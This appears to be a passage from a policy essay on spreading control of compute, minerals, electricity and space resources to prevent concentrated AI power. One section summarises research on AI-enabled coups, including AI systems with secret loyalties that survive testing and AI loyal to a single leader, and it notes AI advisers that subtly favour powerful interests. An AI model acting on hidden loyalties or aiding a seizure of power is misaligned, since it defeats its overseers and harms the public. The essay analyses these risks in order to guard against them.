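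Such measures rely on governments to impose rules on their biggest companies while they still can. They also work better for software than for compute. Copying a chip design doesn't give anyone a factory that can make the chip, and a rival who can connect to a company's AI service still depends on that company's machines.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, also worries about scale. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he recalls the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted small, cheap computers to replace IBM's mainframes. AI is moving in the opposite direction, because adding compute, data and energy makes it more capable. Barak fears that power may by default end up with a few companies or with the AI itself, but he thinks people and legislators can still choose to prevent this. He believes no party, including a well-behaved AI, should have a monopoly on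 intelligence.

Barak also wants checks in place from the start. He rejects letting a trustworthy actor win first and share power afterwards, because revolutions often produce authoritarian governments. Drago and Laine cite the Soviet Union. In Marxist theory, the state was supposed to wither away after a temporary dictatorship, but the concentration of power helped Stalin to rule by terror. Barak assumes that democratic institutions will keep enough power to insist on checks, even when a more centralised system would be more efficient. He offers no plan for dividing the machines. 80,000 Hours is less sure that people will have this choice, because the economic and technical forces behind concentration may be too strong to stop.

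### An AI-assisted coup

Coup plotters have always needed other people, any of whom might refuse or report them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines how AI could remove this obstacle and identifies three main dangers. Armed forces might use AI systems loyal to one leader. Developers might give AI systems secret loyalties that survive testing. And a few people might have exclusive access to AI good enough at hacking, strategy or weapons design to carry out a coup.

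Dividing compute would help most against the risk that one group has exclusive access to the most capable AI. If several independent developers can run equally capable AI, someone plotting to seize power at one of them has no better AI for hacking or strategy than the defenders have. Rivals could also use their own systems to look for secret loyalties in a developer's AI, if they had permission to inspect it. 80,000 Hours warns that outsiders would find such loyalties especially hard to detect if one company's AI were far more sophisticated than anyone else's.

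Divided control would do much less to stop a president who orders the army to adopt AI that obeys only him. Drones and robots can carry their own chips, so cutting off a data centre wouldn't necessarily stop them, and they might use only a tiny part of the world's compute. A coup may not require many of them either. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power without any technological advantage, by persuading other forces not to intervene. Rules requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders would address this danger more directly than any division of compute. Giving governments more oversight of AI companies might even make a coup by officials easier, though it could hinder one by a company.

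After a successful coup, divided control of compute within a country may quickly disappear. The new rulers can order every data-centre owner to obey and send soldiers to those who refuse. If plotters took over the US government and American companies obeyed, the plotters could direct most of the world's AI compute.

Suppliers and data-centre owners abroad could still refuse to cooperate. The data centres that 80,000 Hours wants in other democracies would help if local operators controlled them. Denying the new rulers foreign chips would take months or years to weaken them, too late to save the first country, but it could make it harder for them to dominate the next one.

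### Whether the holders would act

A would-be ruler can take over divided resources one holder at a time if the holders do nothing. To stop this, the holders must be independent, notice the attempt, act in time and be willing to make sacrifices. History provides a test, because states have often faced a neighbour trying to dominate them all.

Balance-of-power theory predicts that threatened states will combine against a rising power. Kenneth Waltz, one of its most influential proponents, held that they had done so throughout history. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) objected that almost all the evidence came from modern Europe and the twentieth-century world. They examined eight case studies of older and non-European systems, including Assyria and its neighbours, ancient India, the rise of Rome, and the Americas before and after Columbus. They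 asked whether states usually resisted a rising power and whether a balance usually resulted, and found that much of the accepted theory failed outside Europe. In an article from the same project, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) concluded that their findings contradicted any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance.

Ancient China, one of the eight cases, shows how balancing can fail. Between 230 and 221 BCE, the state of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals. Qi, the last to fall, stayed out of the fighting while Qin took the other five. It had the resources to help its neighbours, but its leaders preferred to leave the fighting to others, and some of them were no longer independent. Ancient historians record that Qin had bribed Qi's officials.

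Suppliers of AI inputs would face the same temptation. If one of ten chip suppliers cuts off a dangerous customer, it loses the whole sale but gets only a tenth of the benefit, assuming all ten benefit equally. A self-interested supplier will therefore refuse only if the total benefit is more than ten times its loss. It may also suspect that a competitor will make the sale instead, in which case refusing would achieve nothing.

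An attempt to dominate may be easier to notice if it relies on compute than if it relies on some other dangerous technologies. Peterson and colleagues point out that satellites can help inspectors monitor nuclear weapons programmes, which need large facilities, whereas a biological weapons laboratory can be very small. Frontier data centres are also large and use a lot of power, but satellite images cannot show whether their machines are being used to design medicines or plan a coup. 80,000 Hours notes that powerful actors could also hide what they are doing, or supply AI advisers that subtly favour their interests. If AI progress is very fast, people may not understand what is happening until it is too late to act.

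Political scientists disagree about how much of balance-of-power theory holds up. Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and summarised his conclusions in a *Duck of Minerva* blog post, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* He thinks the evidence rules out the stronger versions but is compatible with a weak one, in which competition pushes states to resist a rising power but doesn't guarantee a balance. If the same holds for divided compute, some holders will probably resist, but nobody should count on enough of them doing so.

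The comparison with states is also imperfect. Refusing to sell chips is much cheaper and safer than going to war, so suppliers might resist in cases where ancient kings would not. But an AI-assisted attempt could succeed in days, while ancient conquests usually left the survivors years to respond. Holders could improve their chances by agreeing in advance what would trigger a refusal and how they would share the losses. If all ten chip suppliers refused to sell to the same customer and split the loss from the missed sale equally, each would bear a tenth of the cost and get a tenth of the benefit.

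## Dividing control over minerals, energy, land and water

Governments, grid operators and local councils already refuse AI developers some of the resources they want, though rarely because they fear concentrated AI power. China has restricted exports of gallium since 2023 and of several rare earths since 2025. In August 2026 Texas stopped connecting new data centres to its main grid. These cases give some idea of how much such refusals can achieve and how long they last.

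### How each holder can refuse

A government that controls a mineral usually restricts it through export licences. Exporters must name the buyer and the intended use, and officials can approve, reject or delay the sale. This lets them limit one customer's supply without announcing a ban. But like a refusal to sell new chips, it doesn't affect chips that are already running.

A grid operator can decline to connect a new data centre, and a power company can cut off one that is already running. Most data centres have diesel generators, but only enough fuel to run them for a day or two. A long-term power contract reduces the supplier's control, since the supplier can't lawfully withhold electricity it has promised. A developer that can get gas turbines, fuel and an air permit may not need the grid.

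Councils can refuse permission to build a data centre, but they have much less leverage once it is open. Water authorities can refuse new supplies and, in many places, cut existing ones during a drought. Operators can respond by using sealed cooling loops or air cooling, which need less water but often more electricity, so refusing them water can increase their demand for electricity.

The times in this table are rough estimates for a rich developer whose government doesn't simply overrule the holder.

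| What the holder refuses | When it starts to hurt | What weakens it, and how soon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export licence for a mineral | When stocks run out, in weeks or months | Substitutes in one or two years, new refineries in three to ten |
| Grid connection | When the new site is ready to open | On-site generators, in a year or more |
| Electricity for a running site | After a day or two | Another supplier or on-site generators |
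| Planning consent | Before building starts | A willing council elsewhere, often within months |
| Water | Before opening, or in a drought | Different cooling, in months or a few years |

### China's controls on gallium and rare earths

China announced in July 2023 that companies would need a licence to export gallium or germanium from August. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for new American limits on selling chip technology to China. The ban caused shortages, and Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reported that some companies got supplies by routing shipments through third countries.

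China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of America's trading partners. *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026* (Keen and Georges, 2026) reports that China's exports of rare-earth magnets fell to 1,239 tonnes in May, 74 per cent less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week that month because it was short of magnets. China eased some restrictions in July and added others in October. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October, China suspended the October measures and the metals ban for a year. Magnet exports were back up to 5,952 tonnes in December.

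The truce left much of the system in place. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported in November that China had extended the suspension of the metals ban by only two months, to 27 January 2027. Exporters still need licences and may not sell to the US military. China keeps its leverage by granting short extensions, because it can let the ban return if talks go badly.

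That leverage has worked on trade. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg story, says the controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. But the controls didn't get China everything it wanted. Days before the two presidents met again in November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced tighter limits on China's use of advanced AI chips in overseas data centres.

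A country can remain dependent on a mineral exporter for more than a decade after it starts developing alternatives. China cut off rare-earth exports to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, and Japan responded by building up stocks, recycling, and financing the Australian miner Lynas. Over the next decade, Japan reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from roughly 90 per cent to 60 per cent. In early 2026 China imposed new export controls on Japan. Chinese customs data in Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026) show no exports of dysprosium or terbium oxide to Japan that year. Magnet makers need both for high-temperature magnets.

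### What the controls did to prices and supply

The same material now sells at very different prices inside and outside China. The table's gallium, dysprosium and terbium prices come from the price-reporting agency Fastmarkets. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος published the gallium prices in *Γάλλιο* (2026), and Investing News Network published those for dysprosium and terbium. The yttrium prices come from the investment firm Sprott, as cited in *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article.

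| Material, 2026 | Outside China, per kg | In China, per kg | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallium, June | $2,250 to $2,650 | $288 to $296 | about 8 |
| Terbium oxide, August | $4,200 to $5,000 | $1,180 to $1,270 | about 4 |
| Dysprosium oxide, August | $1,250 to $1,675 | $270 to $330 | about 5 |
| High-purity yttrium oxide, November | about $1,650 | about $9 | about 185 |

By the end of September another agency, Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, put the ratio for dysprosium at 16. Chinese licensing is the main cause of these gaps, but American policy may have added to them. From January 2027 the Pentagon will not be allowed to buy magnets that contain Chinese rare earths, and traders told Fastmarkets that US buyers were paying more to secure other supplies before the deadline.

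High prices have attracted new producers, but slowly. Kitco's *Niche metals test West’s resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026), a Reuters story, cites S&P Global estimates that producers outside China can make only about 5 tonnes of gallium a year. Eight announced projects could raise this to 386 tonnes by 2030, but buyers outside China would still depend on China for 65 per cent of their gallium. New refineries might meet 48 per cent of these buyers' demand for germanium. Substitution has helped some companies. One optics company told Reuters that it had halved its germanium use in 18 months. Others have had to redesign their products.

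*US business group says some critical minerals are ‘nearly unobtainable’ from China* (2026) describes a US-China Business Council survey that found the same slow adjustment in early 2026. Of 38 affected companies, 29 per cent were switching to suppliers outside China, and 47 per cent were looking for an alternative but hadn't found one. The sample is small and consists of companies that do business with China, so it is probably a poor guide to the wider economy.

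Lenders have good reason to hesitate, because a refinery takes years to build and China could end the shortage at any time by approving more licences. Governments have therefore begun to guarantee prices. The Pentagon has promised the American miner MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare-earth ingredient of magnets. When prices outside China fell below that floor in the third quarter of 2026, the guarantee worked as intended, and MP Materials recorded $8.1 million in publicly funded price-protection income.

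### Pax Silica

The broadest response is Pax Silica, a US State Department programme to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. The United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and Britain signed the Pax Silica declaration at the first summit on 12 December 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The EU signed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

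Members of the Pax Silica programme contribute different inputs, according to Investing News Network's *Pax Silica* (2026). Australia supplies rare earths, Japan makes chemicals for lithography, South Korea makes memory and the United Arab Emirates hosts data centres. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan. He supports the programme but found few tangible results by the summer of 2026. It had produced a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to speed up customs checks in Panama, but no clear public-private partnerships to build the supply chain. Money for minerals has mostly come through separate deals, such as the $3.5 billion that the United States and Australia pledged in April.

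If Pax Silica succeeds, it could either spread control or concentrate it. New refineries in Australia, Europe and North America would break up China's near-monopoly. But Bean describes the programme as a hub with spokes, and Washington is the hub. Its members include the countries that make the world's lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, has a separate agreement with the United States. If all these countries followed American export policy, an American government seeking to dominate others through AI would face fewer independent suppliers who could refuse it. For now the declaration isn't binding, so each member can still decide for itself.

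There is little sign that China's controls slowed the growth of AI. The largest American data-centre owners still planned to spend far more in 2026 than in 2025. A data centre needs only small amounts of gallium and rare earths, and a company spending billions on one site can pay eight times the Chinese price for a few kilograms of metal. Makers of infrared lenses can't absorb such prices as easily, and they have struggled most to get germanium. The controls restrained the US government's trade policy, but they don't seem to have restrained the owners of compute in a comparable way. They also left the power to refuse supplies with another strong state, which used it for its own ends.

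### The opposition to data centres

In the United States, the most effective refusals of 2026 came from much smaller holders. An opinion article in the Observer reports that at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, were blocked or delayed in the first quarter, and that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same period. The article gives no source for these figures, and the writer works on ways to train AI across many smaller sites, so has an interest in large ones failing.

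The opponents complain about water, noise, land and the cost of electricity. According to the Observer article, data centres accounted for 63 per cent of one year's rise in the price of keeping power stations available on the PJM grid, which covers 13 states. That cost other customers about $9.3 billion.

Texas had welcomed data centres for years. By the summer of 2026, more than 1,800 large projects, about 90 per cent of them data centres, had asked to join the state's main grid. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) put their combined demand at over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak. Many of these requests were speculative, and the state couldn't easily tell which. When its utility regulator asked 377 data-centre companies about their power and water use, only 28 replied, according to *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center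 projects* (Jacobs).

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered the regulator and the grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre in the queue and approve none until they had finished. Companies had to disclose their finances, power, water use and plans to protect neighbours. They also had to name each project's owners and "controlling interests", according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). Published ownership figures often lack this information. ERCOT stopped its first group study of large projects and stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on.

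The order had large gaps. It didn't apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's area, or to sites that generated all their own power without connecting to the grid (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). In September Abbott tried to close one of these gaps by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres, including the air permits that gas generators need. Two campaign groups reported that the agency sent out preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects within days (Kern, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, 2026). The governor's office replied that the agency had approved no permits.

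Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed stricter laws. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information on local impacts, and the agency resumed issuing permits. One of the first went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre at its Starbase site, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

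The pause on grid connections apparently continued. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public notice lifting it as of 28 November, and ERCOT was due to report its findings on 10 December. By then ERCOT had provisionally put 204 projects, with a demand of 66 gigawatts, in its top tier. It had excluded 373 others, totalling 302 gigawatts, from the first group study. The top tier alone would add demand equal to nearly three-quarters of the grid's record peak.

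### Did the pause check anyone?

The state gained some bargaining power. Ninety-three per cent of the projects that ERCOT contacted answered its questions on local impacts, a far higher response rate than the earlier survey's. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that several operators, including Skybox and the bitcoin miner Mara, publicly committed to the governor's standards within a week of his order. A 2025 state law already requires large new users to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and to accept disconnection in an emergency. These terms protect other customers but give Texans no say in what a data centre's owner does with its AI.

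The largest projects could continue despite the pause. Kern found that most of the data centres under construction had their own power and a signed customer. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at its Abilene campus by September, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around 1 November, during the pause. A refusal of this kind could leave fewer companies in control of compute, because small developers that need the grid have to wait while large ones with their own turbines can keep building. Nobody has yet measured whether the Texas pause had this effect.

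Developers can also move to another state, unless that state refuses too. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reported that New York had imposed a year-long halt in July. The trade publication DCD, which also covered the Texas permit freeze in *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*, reported that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new applications. The county has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. Each new refusal makes moving harder, but developers need only a few willing places, some of which may be abroad. So far the evidence suggests that refusals delay or relocate projects more than they limit the power of the largest companies.

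### What oil states show about ownership and power

Oil provides a longer record of what happens when a ruler controls a valuable resource. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a country's oil and mineral exports, as shares of its economy, predicted its score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale five years later. The model adjusted for income, religion, membership of the OECD club of mostly rich countries, and the country's earlier democracy score. Ross estimated that depending on oil as much as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Countries that depended more on exports of other minerals also tended to be less democratic.

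Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax people lightly and buy their support. They can also pay for more police and soldiers. And their countries' economies can grow without the education and skilled jobs that elsewhere help people organise.

The kind of resource also seems to matter. In *The Varieties of Resource Experience* (2005), Jonathan Isham and colleagues compared developing countries by their main exports, estimating how exports affected the quality of government and how government then affected growth after the mid-1970s. Countries that exported "point-source" resources such as oil and minerals, which come from a few places that one group can seize, scored worse on measures such as the rule of law. Countries whose exports came from many family farms didn't show as strong an effect, and their growth recovered better after the shocks of the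 1970s.

Coffee and cocoa exporters also did badly, even though smallholders grow much of both crops. One possible reason is that dividing the farms achieves little when one actor controls the next stage, and many of these farmers had to sell to a single state marketing board. In Ghana, hundreds of thousands of families grow cocoa, but for decades the government's board was the only legal buyer.

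Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal put more weight on who owns the resource. Their book *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010) compares five former Soviet republics that inherited oil and gas from the same system: Russia, Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. In Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, the state kept ownership and control, and rulers had little reason to build a proper tax system or limit their spending. Russia sold most of its oil industry to domestic owners in the 1990s. The government then needed tax revenue from the owners, who wanted predictable rules, so both had reason to bargain, and Russia adopted a much better tax code.

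This evidence comes from comparing cases, so there is no effect size, and the best example, private ownership of oil in Russia, didn't last. In 2003 the Russian authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, and a state company soon took over its main production unit. Private owners had enough power to bargain over taxes, but not to stop a president who controlled the police and the courts.

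Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo doubt that oil causes dictatorship at all. Comparing countries with one another can make oil look responsible for authoritarianism that existed before the oil was found and would have lasted without it. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they instead followed 168 countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, to see whether a country became less democratic as it came to rely more on resources. On average it didn't, and in many of their tests it became slightly more democratic.

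In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that a single average over two centuries hides a break in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and the money began to go to rulers. When they re-ran Haber and Menaldo's analysis and allowed the effect to change over time, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder democracy after about 1980.

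If Andersen and Ross are right, the oil itself did less harm than one actor gaining control of the income. This supports the case for dividing control but doesn't prove it. Oil prices also rose enormously in the 1970s, so rulers gained control and much larger revenues at nearly the same time, and the two effects are hard to separate. The earlier owners were a few foreign companies, which is very different from dividing a resource among many local holders.

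### Sharing the income or sharing control

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and also owns large stakes in the fields. The money goes into a fund that invests abroad, and governments are expected to spend only about 3 per cent of its value a year. Norwegians benefit through public services, but no citizen can withdraw a share or shut down an oil field. Parliament has control, so the arrangement depends on fair elections. The fund also owns a little over 1 per cent of Nvidia, which brings in income but doesn't give Norway the power to block chip sales.

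Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, after oil income fell, the governor vetoed about half of the money, cutting each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature could set the amount annually, like any other spending. The dividend is popular enough to shape elections, so recipients have some influence as voters. But they couldn't prevent the 2016 cut, and the dividend gives them no control over the oil.

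A dividend paid from AI profits would have the same weakness. It could keep people out of poverty without changing who controls the chips and power stations. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine likewise want a balance of power that doesn't rely on government redistribution alone.

Whether community ownership gives residents control depends on the terms. From 2009 to 2020 Denmark required wind developers to offer at least 20 per cent of a project's shares to people living nearby. Households that bought shares got a return, but the developer could keep the other 80 per cent and make the decisions. If a town's residents own its power station outright and can vote on whom it supplies, they can refuse to supply a data centre.

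People can also control a natural resource without owning shares or receiving dividends. In 2013 India's Supreme Court asked village councils in the Niyamgiri hills of Odisha to decide whether a proposed bauxite mine would violate villagers' religious rights. All twelve councils voted against the mine, and the government rejected it the following year. Vedanta, the multinational company behind the project, had already built a refinery nearby, which it ran on bauxite from elsewhere.

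## When a lead in resources compounds, and who gets the resources nobody owns yet

Even a fair division of minerals, electricity and chips may not last if a holder with slightly more than the others also grows faster. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AI could cause this to happen between countries, and that the leader might end up producing nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the argument speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

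### How a lead compounds

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, one that starts eight times larger stays eight times larger. Davidson expects this to change once there are robots for physical work and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. An economy could then spend its output on more chips and robots, which would act as extra workers and produce more output. Its growth rate would rise as it got bigger, which is called superexponential growth.

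Davidson illustrates it with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y(t) is a country's output after *t* years, Y₀ is its output at the start, and *k* is a constant that sets how strongly size affects growth. The growth rate equals *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose *k* is 0.001 and two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40. They don't trade with each other or copy each other's technology. The larger bloc initially grows at 6 per cent a year and the smaller at 4 per cent. After ten years the larger produces 60 / (1 − 0.6) = 150 and the smaller 40 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 67.

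| Years | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The smaller bloc follows the same path about eight years behind. The delay stays constant, but it produces a larger gap in output as growth speeds up. In Davidson's own example, a country with an economy 50 per cent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If output later doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

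The equation gives the larger bloc infinite output after 16 years and eight months, but a real economy would run short of energy, materials or new ideas well before then. How far a lead grows therefore depends on when those limits take effect. Davidson thinks economies would have to double every couple of years for one country to reach almost all of world output. He finds it plausible that they could eventually double in weeks, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. If those economists are right, a 60 per cent share will tend to stay near 60 per cent.

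### Why half of world output matters

Countries that trade benefit from one another's growth, so a country's growth depends on the size of its whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country with more than half of world output could refuse to trade with the others and still outgrow them, and it could use that threat to get better terms of trade. In this model, the 50 per cent threshold used for the minimum controlling coalition therefore has an economic basis.

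Davidson thinks the United States could pass half of world output if it leads on AI. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 per cent to 8 per cent. If American output also rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 per cent of the total. The same calculation gives China two-thirds. Britain is a weak precedent, though, because its rise took four centuries, started from a tiny base and never brought it close to half.

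A group of allies could reach that point sooner. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent. On these rounded figures, the group would fall below half if any one of the six left, even Australia with its 1.5 per cent. Each could therefore block a plan to outgrow the rest of the world, at least until AI increased the group's lead.

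This can happen even when every holder has less than half. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1 per cent of output. Fifty-one of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25. If this continues, the dominant group shrinks to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. A legal limit on each holder's share wouldn't stop the first round, because each member of the bloc has only 1 per cent. A rule against excluding others from trade would be more useful.

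The 51 might foresee this and decide not to start, since 25 of them would be the next to lose. Davidson gives four reasons they might go ahead anyway. They might accept the risk. A shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, might convince them that they would never split. AI might help them make unbreakable promises. Finally, if the group were a single country, its government could stop half the economy from breaking away. He finds the arguments from ideology and government power the most convincing. But a government strong enough to hold such an economy together would itself be a dangerous concentration of power.

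### Foreign suppliers and copied technology

No country makes everything it needs to keep growing. If the United States cut itself off from trade, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could go on to outgrow the others. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, with the leader's output growing more slowly for a while but never falling. If output is doubling every year or faster, that slowdown may seem a small sacrifice.

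The result depends on everyone losing equally. Suppose the leader produces 60 per cent of world output and loses two thirds of it, while the rest depend less on trade and lose only one third. The leader would then produce 20 per cent of the original total and the rest about 27, so they would outgrow it. Chokepoints controlled by independent parties could cause this kind of loss. Taiwan adds little to world output and isn't among the allies Davidson lists, but a bloc without Taiwan's chip plants might lose far more than that small share suggests. A supplier like ASML could also hold out for better terms if a second AI developer were only a few months behind the first.

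The objection that worries Davidson most is technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century, partly by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed R1 by copying and improving on American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how performance improved when the model used more compute to answer, made such systems much easier to reproduce. Foreign companies can also train models on the outputs of an AI service, or buy a robot and take it apart.

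A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to block many of these sales, even though they make its own companies richer. Those companies would have strong reasons to resist, because much of what they need is abroad. Davidson gives the example of American AI systems that show German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would start out in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for this business, German firms might keep most of the profit, whereas a single company could charge monopoly prices and take most of it. Dividing compute among several developers in the leading country could therefore help other countries keep up.

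Rivals must also copy the leader's technology fast enough to keep up. If the leader's AI makes technology advance 100 times faster, a six-month lead equals 50 years of progress at the old rate. Engineers without similar AI could hardly catch up, and whatever they copied would soon be obsolete. Engineers with AI nearly as good as the leader's could copy much faster. This is an argument for independently controlled data centres in other countries, since a company that rents out its AI might ban customers from using it to copy the company's technology.

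Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. Davidson thinks the most likely version is a US-led group extending today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try. Davidson is unsure whether diffusion would keep the leader below 90 per cent.

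He also asks whether a single company could do it. A company with a monopoly on the best AI would have nearly all the world's mental labour, but it would still need factories and machines. Davidson values the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up, its capital would need to double every month to exceed that total, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates one doubling a year just after AGI, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the nine months should start when AI is more advanced, which improves the company's chances, but he still considers success unlikely. The company would also have to keep its own government from intervening.

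A country can outgrow others without controlling them. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and vastly larger than North Korea's, but both countries have nuclear weapons, and the United States can't dictate to either. Davidson deliberately leaves out military questions. A country with 90 per cent of world output might eventually develop a defence against nuclear weapons, but its rivals might see that coming and attack first.

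### The race for the Sun's energy

Davidson's second argument is that even without superexponential growth, a country could get ahead by taking resources that nobody owns, such as those in the high seas and especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If machines in space could collect the rest, and raw materials didn't run out, output could rise about a billionfold. A country that took nearly all of that energy would have more than 99.9 per cent of the resources in use.

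It is less clear how a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system, and Davidson leaves the question open. He says one might expect it to get only 60 per cent, particularly if other countries realised that they would be at its mercy if it got everything. But the country might convince the others that it would respect their sovereignty, or arriving first might give it a decisive advantage.

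Who gets unclaimed resources depends partly on how long a head start the leader has. Suppose two blocs start building solar collectors in space in proportion to their economies, 60 to 40. Each uses the energy to build more, so its collectors double every year. If both start on the same day, the larger bloc keeps 60 per cent of the collectors. If it starts five years earlier, it has 48 times as many as its rival when the rival begins, or 98 per cent of the total. A head start of about two years and seven months is enough for 90 per cent.

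The rival could still catch up by building faster or spending far more at the start. But it might not notice the danger in time, because this kind of growth looks modest until near the end. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University calculated that self-copying machines could dismantle the planet Mercury for solar collectors in about 31 years, and that most of the material would come in the last four. Nobody has built such machines, and they might work much more slowly in practice. The leader could also shade its rivals' collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun.

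A race for space matters most if several powers are still roughly balanced on Earth. If one bloc has already outgrown everyone else, the race may matter little, since that bloc would probably get to space first too. Competition for other stars would come later, and whoever controlled most of the Sun's energy would have a large advantage, because launching fast spacecraft takes an enormous amount of energy.

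A country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking a share of space no larger than its share of world output. Davidson imagines a leader whose better technology gives it 90 per cent of world output. Once its technology stops improving, other countries can catch up and its share will fall. But if it has already taken 90 per cent of the solar system, the other countries together will have only a ninth of its resources, even after they match its technology. A safeguard that divides the resources in use today would therefore fail if one actor could take the unclaimed ones.

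### Inheritance Day

Drexler proposed a remedy in the notes to *Engines of Creation*. He rejected giving space resources to whoever used them first, because someone could send out self-copying machines to claim every object they reached. He also rejected sharing everything equally and re-dividing it for each new generation. Under that rule, even if 99 per cent of people limited their families, the other 1 per cent could keep multiplying until they had nearly everything and everyone was poor.

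Drexler preferred to divide space equally among everyone alive on a single date, which he called Inheritance Day. The shares would be permanent, and their owners could sell them or pass them on. Parents would have to provide for their children out of their own shares, so large families would not gain at others' expense. He thought people could agree on equal division because it is the obvious choice when no other split stands out.

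He suggested 12 April 2011 for Inheritance Day, fifty years after Yuri Gagarin's flight and thirty after the first space shuttle launch. If someone found a way to raise human reproduction tenfold before then, the day would move to the previous April, so that nobody could produce extra claimants. Lewis (2009), a biochemist who liked the scheme, warned that the date was far too close for countries to reach agreement, and it passed without an agreement.

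The proposal by Peterson and colleagues to give everyone a share of space builds on Drexler's idea. They worried that people with no experience of managing wealth would make foolish mistakes early on, so they proposed giving everyone some tradeable resources at once and holding most of the rest in trust, to be released gradually, as wealthy parents do for young heirs. This would provide a steady stream of capital, and owners who sold their first allotment too cheaply would still receive more.

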